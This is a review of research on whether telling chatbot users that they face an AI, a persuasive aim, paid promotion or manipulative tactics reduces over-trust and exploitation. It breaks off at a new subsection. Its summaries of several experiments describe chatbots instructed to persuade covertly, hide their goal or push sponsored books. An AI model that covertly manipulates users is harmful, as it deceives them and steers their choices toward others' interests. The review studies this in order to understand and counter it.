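# Whether telling users what an AI system is and what it is for reduces over-trust and exploitation

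## What a chatbot can disclose, and what disclosure is meant to change

Chatbot disclosure means telling a chatbot's users something about it that they might not otherwise know: that it is a machine, that a campaign has instructed it to persuade them, that an advertiser has paid for one of its recommendations, or that it makes mistakes. Lawmakers, companies and researchers see disclosure as a remedy for two problems. Users may accept a chatbot's output when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance, and the people who deploy a chatbot may use it to steer users towards choices that serve someone else's interests. How well disclosure works against either problem depends on what users learn from it.

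In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy proposals with a chatbot that introduced itself as campaign outreach. The chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, was instructed to act as a canvasser, lead with the most compelling facts and research findings, and persuade the participant to support the proposal without revealing that this was the goal. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the notice around it varied. One group saw no notice. A second group had to spend at least ten seconds on a card that carried the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and described the conversation partner as "an AI chatbot, not a person". A banner above and below the chat window repeated this. The last group saw the same card with added text that said "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion",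 named the policy it would argue for, disclosed that it had been told not to reveal this aim, and quoted the opening of its instructions.

The shorter card is an identity disclosure, which tells people they are dealing with an AI system. It follows the logic of Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are interacting with AI. An identity disclosure repeated during use, say every three hours, is called a reminder. The longer card adds an intent disclosure, which states what the system has been instructed to achieve. Users cannot work out the intent from the identity, because a chatbot that explains a housing policy evenly and one that campaigns for it would have the same identity disclosure.

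Shops can also use a sponsorship label, a mark showing that someone has paid to have a product or message promoted. Such labels come from search pages and social media, where the promoted item has its own slot. In a conversation, the system that answers the question also chooses which products to mention and how to describe them, and a label on the product doesn't show this. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) therefore combined a label with a brief intent disclosure. They had 2,012 frequent e-book readers pick a book from a large catalogue, most of them with a chatbot's help. They designated a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, and in some versions they instructed the chatbot to push those titles. In one of these versions, the word "Sponsored" appeared next to the promoted titles, and participants were warned beforehand that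 the chatbot would promote some products.

These notices all appear before or beside the conversation. A tactic disclosure appears within it and identifies the manipulative technique in a particular reply. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that does this. A tag under a suspect message labels the pressure it applies as emotional, cognitive or social. Opening the tag highlights the relevant wording and shows the name of the tactic (such as flattery, scarcity or an appeal to authority), how it may influence the user, and the hidden incentive it could serve. One of the 12 people who tried an early version had felt that the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and said the tags made this feeling more apparent. The chatbot in that version was often so blatantly manipulative that people noticed without help and had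 little reason to open the tags, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

The most familiar notice on commercial chatbots is a disclaimer that the system can be wrong. It belongs to none of these categories, and it leaves out the system's aims. In practice the categories mix. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed Americans a warning about large language models, the kind of AI system behind current chatbots. The warning said that the models "sometimes make honest mistakes", but also that they can have motives other than accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. Nobody can tell from such a design whether the sentence about mistakes or the sentences about motives produced the effect.

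People judge a source on its expertise (whether it knows the truth) and its trustworthiness (whether it will tell the truth), an old distinction from communication research that *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) sets out. Disclaimers concern expertise, while intent disclosures, sponsorship labels and tactic disclosures concern trustworthiness. An identity disclosure directly addresses neither, so users have to rely on their own ideas about what machines know and whom they serve.

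### Trust, reliance, attitudes, purchases and attachment

Experiments on disclosure measure different outcomes, which can change independently. Stated trust is the easiest to measure, because researchers only have to ask. Jaidka and Cai define trust in a chatbot as the willingness to accept and act on its output without independent verification. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. They cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which two thirds of respondents used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it. Regular use is a loose measure of reliance, because a person can consult a chatbot every day and check everything. Few people seem to check, though. A study that tracked the browsing of 900 American adults found that those who saw an AI-generated summary clicked on one of its sources in 1% of visits. Many designers want calibrated trust, which is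 high where the system deserves it and low where it does not, so a general fall in trust is not in itself a success.

An experiment with real money also found that a large difference in trust need not produce a difference in behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The experimenters told people truthfully which kind of adviser they had. Participants rated the AI adviser as 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human one, and its advice as more convincing by almost as much. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice,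 and none of the differences was statistically significant. This may be partly because the two kinds of adviser recommended similar sums, averaging £36.70 from the AI and £35.90 from the humans when they named an amount, which left little chance for greater trust in the AI to affect donations. The experiment therefore does not show that trust never matters.

People can likewise rate a chatbot lower without changing what they believe. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a chatbot that covertly adapted its persuasion to users' physiological signals. After the researchers disclosed this, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their attitudes still moved in the same direction. The disclosure always came at the midpoint of the session, so tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings.

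Orchinik and Rand found the opposite pattern. Across their two experiments, with 3,208 participants, a persuasive chatbot changed attitudes 48% less when participants received the warning. General trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, which was not significantly different from zero, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the warning's effect.

For purchases, Salvi and colleagues recorded separately whether participants picked a sponsored book, whether they then preferred to keep the book or take a dollar instead, and whether they noticed that anything had been promoting particular titles. A chatbot instructed to persuade nearly tripled the share who picked a sponsored book, compared with an ordinary search page that placed sponsored titles near the top. The share who kept their book was between 30.3% and 38.7% in every version, with no significant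 differences. The chatbot changed which book people chose, but they valued it about as much as participants in the other versions valued theirs. Whether that counts as harm depends on whether the concern is the buyer's satisfaction or who made the choice.

Attachment differs most from the other outcomes. It matters most for companion chatbots, which people use for ongoing social or romantic relationships. Jaidka and Cai cite research in which users formed companionship bonds with chatbots whether or not the output was accurate. If that is right, a disclaimer about errors addresses accuracy, which the bond does not depend on.

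### Persuasion knowledge and forewarning

Researchers who expect intent disclosure to protect people usually start from the persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright (1994) developed for advertising and sales in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*. Earlier theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders. Friestad and Wright argued that people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them, and use this knowledge to adjust their opinions of the product and the seller. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe this knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to gain from them.

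Disclosure works mainly by changing what users take a chatbot's statements to mean. When a shop assistant tells a customer that a coat suits him, he treats the remark as evidence about the coat if he thinks it is an opinion, but as evidence about the assistant once he recognises it as a sales technique. Similarly, a user who takes a chatbot's run of statistics for thoroughness can come to see it as advocacy after learning that the chatbot has been instructed to lead with whatever favours one side.

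For this to happen, the user has to have the motive in mind at the right moment. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026), a study of AI shopping advice, cites Campbell and Kirmani's (2000) finding that consumers scrutinise a recommendation more when its commercial motive is salient. The information also has to be new. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue from earlier research on sponsored posts that disclosure adds little where the intent to persuade is already obvious. Telling users that they are talking to an AI also adds little if they already know it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98–99% of participants in every group, including the group given no notice, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

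Long before chatbots, psychologists tested the effect of forewarning, which means telling people that someone is about to try to persuade them. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, pooled the experiments in two meta-analyses. They expressed each effect as *d*, the difference between warned and unwarned groups in standard deviations. Negative values mean movement away from the persuader's position.

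When experimenters measured attitudes after the appeal, warned people had moved less than people who heard the same appeal without warning. The pooled effect was *d* = −0.38 over 17 studies (95% confidence interval −0.48 to −0.28), or −0.42 in a model that allows the true effect to vary between studies. The protection was only partial, because in the seven studies that also included people who received neither warning nor appeal, warned people still ended up closer than that group to the persuader's position, by 0.21. That estimate is less certain, since its interval in the model with varying effects is −0.15 to 0.61, which includes zero.

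Before the message, warnings had the opposite effect. In 20 studies that measured attitudes between the warning and the message, warned people had already shifted towards the position they expected to hear (*d* = 0.37). Wood and Quinn argue that people who expect to lose an argument concede in advance to avoid feeling gullible later. Consistent with this, the shift was large when the coming speaker was an expert (0.71), absent when the speaker was a peer (−0.04), and almost absent when the experimenter announced that the message had been cancelled. Testing a disclosure card by asking for opinions before the conversation could therefore give misleading results.

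Resistance after the appeal seems to require thought. Six experiments varied how much the topic mattered to the audience, in several cases by telling students that a new university policy would start soon or only in the distant future. Warnings produced strong resistance when the topic mattered to people (−0.92) and none when it did not (−0.01). Resistance was also greater in three studies that asked people to write down their thoughts between the warning and the message (−0.64). In three studies that distracted people with another task during that interval, the warning had no significant effect (+0.20). On this account, a warning gives people a reason to argue back, but they also need the interest and time to do so. A warning would therefore probably do more for a voter with a stake in a tax proposal than for a reader choosing a novel.

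These results may not hold for chatbots. The studies that Wood and Quinn pooled used only prepared messages that contradicted what the audience already thought. A chatbot can reply to each of the user's objections, which a prepared message can't do, and it often recommends things the user has no settled opinion about.

An alternative explanation of resistance is reactance, an idea the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966. When people feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose or to hold an opinion, they tend to push back to restore it. If reactance explained the resistance, a warning that someone intends to persuade should provoke more of it than a warning that gives only the topic and the position. Wood and Quinn found practically no difference (−0.45 against −0.42), but they left the question open because few of the original experiments had checked what the warnings made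 people feel. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did ask participants about this, and found that their intent disclosure raised counterarguing by about half a point on a seven-point scale compared with the identity disclosure. Anger rose by 0.13, which was not significant, and stayed near the bottom of the scale. This pattern looks more like scrutiny than anger, although participants answered these questions after reporting their attitudes, so the order of cause and effect remains uncertain.

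### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how suspicion about an adviser's motive should change the weight a user gives the advice. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain laptop is the best one for her, and an adviser endorses that claim. An honest adviser would endorse it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. A biased adviser would endorse it either way. The user puts the probability that the adviser is biased at *b*.

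She will hear an endorsement with probability 0.8(1 − *b*) + *b* if the claim is true and 0.2(1 − *b*) + *b* if it is false. Since she started at 50%, her new belief in the claim is the first probability divided by the sum of the two, or (0.8 + 0.2*b*) / (1 + *b*). By the same rule, the endorsement should also raise the probability she assigns to the adviser being biased, to 2*b* / (1 + *b*), because biased advisers endorse more often.

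| Probability of bias before the advice | Belief in the claim after an endorsement | Probability of bias after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 10% | 75% | 18% |
| 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 90% | 52% | 95% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% |

An intent disclosure changes *b*. If a user with little suspicion reads that the shop has instructed the chatbot to sell this laptop, she moves from near the top of the table to near the bottom, and the endorsement then has almost no effect on her belief. A notice that reads only "this is an AI" does not change *b*, so her belief ends up the same as it would have without the notice.

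The exception is a user who treats the fact that the adviser is a machine as evidence about its motive, which can raise or lower trust. Someone who puts the chance of bias at 50% for a human salesman and 10% for a machine should believe the endorsement more after reading the label, at 75% instead of 60%. The high trust in AI advisers that Maier and colleagues found is consistent with this reasoning. But their AI advisers also wrote about eight times as many words as the human ones and gave reasons far more often, which may explain the ratings just as well. A visible profit motive could reverse the advantage. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* cites a 2026 finding by Farmer and Harding that explicit signals of such a motive can lower what people will pay for a product recommended by AI, relative to one recommended by a human.

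In this example, a badly aimed warning can make the user trust an honest adviser too little. If it raises her suspicion from 0% to 50%, the adviser's endorsement leaves her 60% confident in the claim, when 80% was justified. Suspicion doesn't weaken advice against the adviser's supposed interest, because only an honest adviser ever declines to endorse the claim. A refusal lowers her confidence to 20% however suspicious she was.

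Real advisers choose which arguments to give, so their advice can backfire. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models a speaker who wants to inform the listener but may also want her to reach a particular conclusion, with a parameter β setting how much. When β is zero, the speaker only wants to inform. A listener who suspects that β is above zero discounts what she hears. She also draws conclusions from what the speaker leaves out, because someone keen to convince her would have used a strong argument if he had one. In the laptop example, suppose that a strong argument for the laptop exists with probability 0.8 if it is the best choice and 0.2 if it is not, and that a salesman always uses the strong argument when he has it. If he offers only a weak one, her belief that the laptop is the best choice should fall from 50% to 20%. If she had taken him for a neutral adviser,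 the same weak argument might have raised her belief slightly.

The calculation treats an endorsement as a verdict without reasons, but chatbots usually give reasons, and a user can check these whatever the motive behind them. For example, a user can check whether a battery lasts eleven hours. This is one explanation for why Wood and Quinn's warned audiences still moved somewhat towards the speaker's position, although the calculation implies that a user in the bottom row of the table should not move at all. However, a persuader can choose which true facts to present, and the user cannot check the ones it leaves out.

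The formula also leaves out feelings. A lonely person can put the probability of bias at 90% and still want to keep talking, and a flattered person can recognise the flattery and still enjoy it. Smith and colleagues note from earlier research on disclosure that people sometimes feel more pressure to follow advice once they distrust it, and that some recognise a manipulation without changing their behaviour.

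## Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Disclosing that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's campaign chatbot was an AI made almost no difference to how far it moved people's opinions. Participants rated a policy on three 0–100 sliders before and after the conversation, and the researchers averaged the three ratings to measure support. Support rose by 12.6 points among the 509 people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among the 494 who saw the European Commission's badge and the banner. After adjusting for people's starting positions, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.06 points.

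The notice changed little else. People who saw it felt about as warmly towards the chatbot as people who did not, found it no more manipulative, and were no more aware that it was trying to persuade them. They had paid attention to the notice, since 97.8% of them correctly recalled it afterwards. Only the longer card, which disclosed the chatbot's intent, reduced persuasion.

### What an equivalence test adds

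An experiment can fail to find a difference because none exists or because it had too few participants to detect one. An ordinary significance test can't distinguish between these cases. In an equivalence test, researchers name in advance the smallest effect that would matter, and then have to show that the true effect is smaller.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set their limits at 3.7 points in either direction, or about 0.15 standard deviations. They then ran two one-sided tests, one for whether disclosure lowered persuasion by 3.7 points or more and the other for whether it raised persuasion by at least that much. The estimate of 0.06 had a standard error of 1.23, so it was about three standard errors from each limit, and they rejected both possibilities (*p* = 0.002).

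A 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. The test is passed if the whole interval lies inside the limits, and here it ran from −1.97 to 2.08. (The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% risk of error.) The interval is more informative than the test result because the limits were fairly generous. A disclosure that removed 3.7 points would have cancelled 29% of the chatbot's effect, which a regulator might well consider worthwhile. The interval suggests that the disclosure removed at most about 2 points, or 16%.

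The result applies to 60 issues that the researchers chose because chatbots had strongly shifted opinion on them in an earlier experiment. They wanted the chatbot to be persuasive so that the disclosure would have an effect to reduce. They found no significant effect of the disclosure in either the more persuadable or the less persuadable half of the issues.

Their explanation is that nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Among the people who saw no notice, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing one. The chatbot's polished, fact-heavy replies had probably made this obvious. If this explanation is complete, telling people that they are talking to an AI should reduce persuasion when they do not already know.

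### Messages and conversations that people could take for human

Written messages are useful for testing the effect of disclosure because readers have fewer clues about who wrote them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated argument for one of four policies. The policies concerned geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms, subjects chosen because few people had firm views on them. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same text. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model trained in US policy had written it, told another that a policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author.

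In the group that received no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Most readers therefore learned something new from the AI label, and 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, but the AI label had no detectable effect on this shift (a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). It also made no significant difference to how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it. Gallegos and colleagues reported no equivalence test, but their interval would fit inside Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's limits.

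A comparison with an unlabelled group understates the effect of a label, because some readers have already guessed the author. Suppose the AI label made the message 3 points less persuasive among the 39% who would otherwise have credited a human, and had no effect on everyone else. The average would fall by only 1.2 points, which these data cannot rule out. Comparing the AI label with the human label avoids the problem, since the two groups held nearly opposite beliefs about the author. Support rose 1.04 points less under the AI label (−2.89 to 0.80). Among people who believed the label, the gap was 1.82 points, just short of significance (*p* = 0.063). People may therefore be slightly less persuaded by a message they think a machine wrote. Gallegos and colleagues found a significant reduction of about 3 points among older people, but not in the other subgroups they examined.

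Their label also described the AI as an expert. That description could have offset a loss caused by the word "AI", and a plain badge would not offset it.

Earlier research had suggested a larger penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. But the experiment measured how persuasive people found the arguments, not how much their attitudes changed.

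People can also mistake a chatbot for a human. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, some other belief that most experts reject. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against the belief in a two-round chat. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither calling the chatbot an expert nor giving it a more human tone made a significant difference.

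The word "expert" only implied that the partner was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the people in that group described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Those who thought they had talked to a human changed their beliefs about as much as those who suspected an AI. A Bayesian comparison favoured a model without the description or the tone by more than 500,000 to 1, but that model left out six terms, so the ratio does not measure the evidence on the description alone. More people quit the study in the expert group (47.5% against 42.7%), but the conclusion held when Boissin and colleagues assumed that nobody who quit had changed their mind.

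Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found a different result on a subject with more at stake for the participants. They recruited British and American adults with negative views of the Covid-19 vaccine and kept 554 for the analysis. Participants debated a Covid conspiracy theory they chose with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, while a control group chatted with it about the fire service. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points when participants knew they were debating an AI, and by about 13 points when the researchers presented the chatbot as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The difference was 5.9 points (2.6 to 9.2).

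The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine. Instead, participants rated the openly artificial partner as less neutral and a greater threat to their freedom to decide. In a statistical analysis, perceived neutrality accounted for much of the gap.

However, Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their supposedly human partner was human. If sceptical people are also harder to persuade, excluding them made the human label look more effective than it was. Assuming about 185 people in each group, the average fall under the human label would shrink from 13 points to 11 if the 87 had responded like the AI group, and to 9 if none of them had changed their minds. The human label would still have some advantage in both cases, but in the second it would be too small for an experiment of this size to establish.

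### Calls from a machine

Disclosure had a much larger effect in sales calls. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a scripted sales call from either a voice chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not say they were machines sold as much as proficient workers did. When the chatbot disclosed its identity at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The experiment took place before ChatGPT, when far fewer people had ever held a useful conversation with a machine.

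A more recent field experiment found a smaller loss. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. Its voice chatbot phones drivers, describes a load and a route, and asks whether they could take it. They randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to different versions of the call. In the standard version, the chatbot said hello and introduced itself as the dispatcher. In the disclosure version, it first said it was an AI customer service agent. Other versions added human-like interjections such as "well" and fillers such as "um", with or without the disclosure.

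The table gives the results for four versions, based on the regressions in Xu, Dai and Yan's *Online Appendix*. The changes are in percentage points relative to the standard call.

| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers who intended to accept the load |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 85% | about 35% |
| With disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| With interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
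| With interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

The loss, given as "around 11%" in the published summary, is 11 percentage points, or 13% of the responses that the standard call received. The human-like cues roughly offset this loss, but disclosure still had an effect. Among calls with both interjections and fillers, the response rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for those with the disclosure.

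Customers who respond less to a call do not necessarily think worse of the firm. An experiment in text-based customer care found no significant effect of disclosing that the representative was a chatbot, and customers interviewed for the study cared more about its willingness to help and its friendly tone. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, too, the identity disclosure hardly changed people's views on whether the campaign's methods were acceptable (−0.05 on a seven-point scale). But customers who contact a help desk already want something from it, while the truck drivers had not asked for a call.

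### Cooperating with a known machine

Economic games measure trust by what people do with money. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues ran five standard two-player games online for *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), with 2,905 people in the main experiment. In some rounds ChatGPT decided on behalf of the other player, who still received the winnings, so anyone who cheated ChatGPT was cheating a person.

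People treated the machine worse in all five games. In the trust game, a player can give money to a partner, who receives triple the amount and decides how much to return. When a human would decide, 74% of players handed the money over, compared with 62% when ChatGPT would. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both defect. Cooperation fell from 56% to 49% when ChatGPT decided instead of a human. Experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the overall loss.

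Another group made their decisions without knowing whether the other player had delegated the choice to ChatGPT. Most expected others to delegate, and players did so 41% of the time. Yet these participants behaved as though they were dealing with a human. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that people who are unsure treat their partner as a person. If so, telling people they are dealing with a machine can change their behaviour even when they already suspect it.

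The design may exaggerate the difference. Participants who knew when ChatGPT was deciding had to state separate choices for a human partner and for ChatGPT, which may have suggested that the choices should differ. They also got no feedback between games, so they could not learn how ChatGPT played.

Experiments that let people talk to the machine, or watch what it does, find that disclosure matters less. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner and a short exchange of messages each round. In the main version, participants knew whether their partners were humans or machines. The researchers made each AI agent selfish, fair or always cooperative. The fair agents weighed both players' interests but slightly favoured their own, and people cooperated with them about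 as much as with humans. People cooperated much less with the selfish agents. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the always cooperative agents than with humans, and often broke their promises to these agents.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the experiment without telling people what their partners were, and the main results stayed the same. The agents' behavior mattered more than whether people had been told about them. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) found that in another prisoner's dilemma, with repeated rounds, a single exchange of messages before play raised cooperation with an AI from 49% to 84%. When players could chat before every round, they cooperated with the AI as much as with a human. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) similarly found that in groups, people's cooperation depended on what the rest of the group did, not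 on whether a partner was labeled human or AI.

### When an identity disclosure matters

Some of these results can be explained if disclosure works only on people who would otherwise assume they were dealing with a human. This fits the British chatbot experiment, where almost nobody was mistaken, and the behaviour of Dvorak and colleagues' uncertain players. It also fits the phone calls, since a driver has good reason to think a voice that introduces itself as the dispatcher is a person.

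It cannot explain why Gallegos and colleagues found no effect, because most readers who saw no label did not think that an AI had written the message. It also cannot explain why Boissin and colleagues' chatbot did no better among the many people who took it for a human. A mistaken belief about the speaker seems to be necessary for an identity disclosure to have much effect, but not sufficient.

How much else people know when they decide probably matters too. Gallegos and colleagues' readers had a whole argument in front of them and could judge it the same way whoever had written it. Boissin and colleagues likewise attribute their chatbot's success to the facts it supplied. By contrast, the truck driver knows almost nothing except that a machine is calling when he decides whether to keep listening, and Dvorak and colleagues' players had to choose without communicating. In such cases, people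 fall back on their general opinion of machines. Luo and colleagues' finding that disclosure reduced sales less when it came late in the call supports this account, because by then customers had heard the offer.

The Covid debates are the main exception. Participants read three rounds of detailed argument, but the AI label still seemed to weaken the argument's effect. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people with a personal stake in a question use the source as extra evidence, and that the public has grown warier of chatbots since the earlier experiments. However, the British participants used their campaign chatbot in July 2026, and telling them it was an AI did not make them warier. The difference in stakes is therefore the more likely explanation, although no experiment has yet varied both the stakes and the label.

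### Protection or lost benefit

If disclosure makes fewer people respond to an offer, it protects them when the offer is bad for them and deprives them of something useful when it is good. The freight experiment allows a rough check. Disclosure stopped 11 in every 100 drivers from responding, but the share of all drivers who intended to take the load did not fall. Among those who responded, the share who intended to accept was 7.5 percentage points higher with disclosure. The simplest explanation is that most of the drivers who dropped out would have turned the load down anyway. If so, disclosure spared them a pointless conversation, and the platform lost little.

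This conclusion is tentative. The 95% confidence interval for the acceptance estimate is roughly −2.4 to +4.0 points, so a small loss of willing drivers is possible. The chatbot also recorded only drivers' intentions and left the price for a later conversation with a person.

The earlier sales calls are harder to defend in this way, because purchases themselves fell. Whether customers were better off depends on whether the product suited them, which we can't tell from sales figures. The undisclosed chatbot sold as well as a good salesperson, but that doesn't mean it gave good advice. Some customers may also not want to talk to a machine, whatever it offers, and disclosure lets them hang up.

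The loss is clearer in the Covid debates. If the label does weaken the chatbot's arguments, some people who learn that they are talking to an AI will keep a false belief they would otherwise have doubted. The label would presumably also weaken the arguments of a chatbot that spread such beliefs, because it doesn't indicate whether the chatbot's claims are true.

Being wary of ChatGPT protected people in one of Dvorak and colleagues' games but reduced their earnings in another. As the recipient in the trust game, ChatGPT showed little trustworthiness, so people who kept their money were right to be wary. In the stag hunt, where cooperating pays best if the partner also cooperates, ChatGPT always cooperated. Players who cooperated with it earned 8 units, and those who played safe earned 5. Yet 30% of people played safe with ChatGPT, compared with 24% with a human partner. In both games, people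 knew that they were dealing with ChatGPT but did not know how it would play.

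## Telling people that a chatbot is trying to change their views

Telling people that a campaign chatbot was trying to change their views cut its effect on those views roughly in half. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, support for the policy rose by 6.3 points among the 497 people who saw a notice disclosing the chatbot's aim, compared with about 13 points among people who saw no notice or one disclosing only its identity. The chatbot could not adapt its arguments to the notice because its server had no data on which notice each participant had seen.

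The table compares people who saw the intent disclosure with people who saw only the identity disclosure.

| Outcome | Scale | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the policy | 0–100 | −6.8 (−9.3 to −4.4) |
| Awareness of a persuasion attempt | 1–7 | +0.71 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Perceived manipulation | 1–7 | +0.62 (0.41 to 0.83) |
| Counterarguing | 1–7 | +0.49 (0.31 to 0.67) |
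| Anger | 1–7 | +0.13 (−0.02 to 0.27) |
| Warmth towards the chatbot | 0–100 | −5.0 (−7.8 to −2.3) |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods | 1–7 | −0.34 (−0.51 to −0.17) |
| Wish to penalise the campaign | 1–7 | +0.35 (0.20 to 0.51) |

People who saw the intent disclosure also argued back more openly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched the chats for phrases such as "I doubt" and "not convinced", and found them in the messages of 15.5% of this group, about twice the share in either of the other groups. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. They resisted by engaging with the chatbot, although they had to complete two rounds before they could leave.

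Many participants were suspicious even without a disclosure. The conversation was openly campaign outreach, and people who saw no disclosure scored about 4.6 out of 7 for awareness that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The intent disclosure raised this to about 5.2. It might have a larger effect where users have no hint of a campaign, for example with an assistant they use every day for other things. The disclosure could also have worked better if everyone had absorbed it. Only 79.1% correctly recalled it afterwards, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those who did, assuming it had no effect on those who didn't.

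Participants reacted only mildly against the campaign. Even after reading that it had told its chatbot to hide its goal, they rated the campaign's methods at about 4.5 out of 7 for acceptability, just above the midpoint. But a campaign that expects any penalty has a reason not to disclose its intent voluntarily. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that an intent disclosure relies on the campaign's own report, which may not be true.

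*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison for the remaining 6.3 points. In that study, AI systems and human persuaders argued for policies in text chats with British adults. Persuaders from the general public shifted opinion by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. The comparison is rough because the issues and the exact measure differed from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, but it suggests that a chatbot with a prominent intent disclosure still persuades about as well as a person who is trying to.

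### A four-sentence warning

Orchinik and Rand tested a much lighter intervention. Their general warning describes in four sentences what large language models can do, without mentioning the chatbot the participant is about to use. In their first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which relied on either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 contested questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against the participant's initial view. If that view was near the middle of the scale, the researchers chose at random which side the chatbot would argue.

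The warning reduced attitude change by 1.8 points in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.9) and by 3.2 points in the second, although the second interval just included zero. Orchinik and Rand pooled both experiments and estimated a reduction of 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%), or 2.1 points (0.7 to 3.4).

The warning's effect looks large as a percentage but small in points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure also removed about half of the persuasion effect, but that was 6.8 points, more than three times the reduction from the other warning, because their chatbot changed people's views more when there was no disclosure. Percentages are useful for estimating how much of a chatbot's influence depends on users not thinking about its motives. A regulator deciding whether to require a warning would care more about the points, because they show how much less people's opinions change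 when they are warned.

The two figures also seem to contradict each other. Without a warning, attitudes moved by 8.4 points on average, and 2.1 is a quarter of 8.4, not half. The weighting probably explains this. Orchinik and Rand estimated the effect separately for each topic or style of argument, then averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 4 points on a topic with many participants and by 20 points on a topic with few, and a warning halves both effects. The warning removes 2 points on the first topic and 10 on the second. If the first topic gets 95% of the weight, the average reduction is 2.4 points. But the same method weights starting effects almost equally when they vary widely, so the average starting effect would be about 12 points. The average reduction would then be only 20% of the average starting effect, although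 the warning halved the effect on each topic.

Orchinik and Rand avoided this problem by calculating the percentages before averaging them. Even so, the 48.1% may understate the protection. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. This chatbot nearly always argued in the milder direction, and a warning cannot prevent that drift. If attitudes moved by 4 points and 1 of those points was drift, a warning that removed 2 points would have removed half of the total change but two thirds of the real persuasion.

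### General and specific warnings

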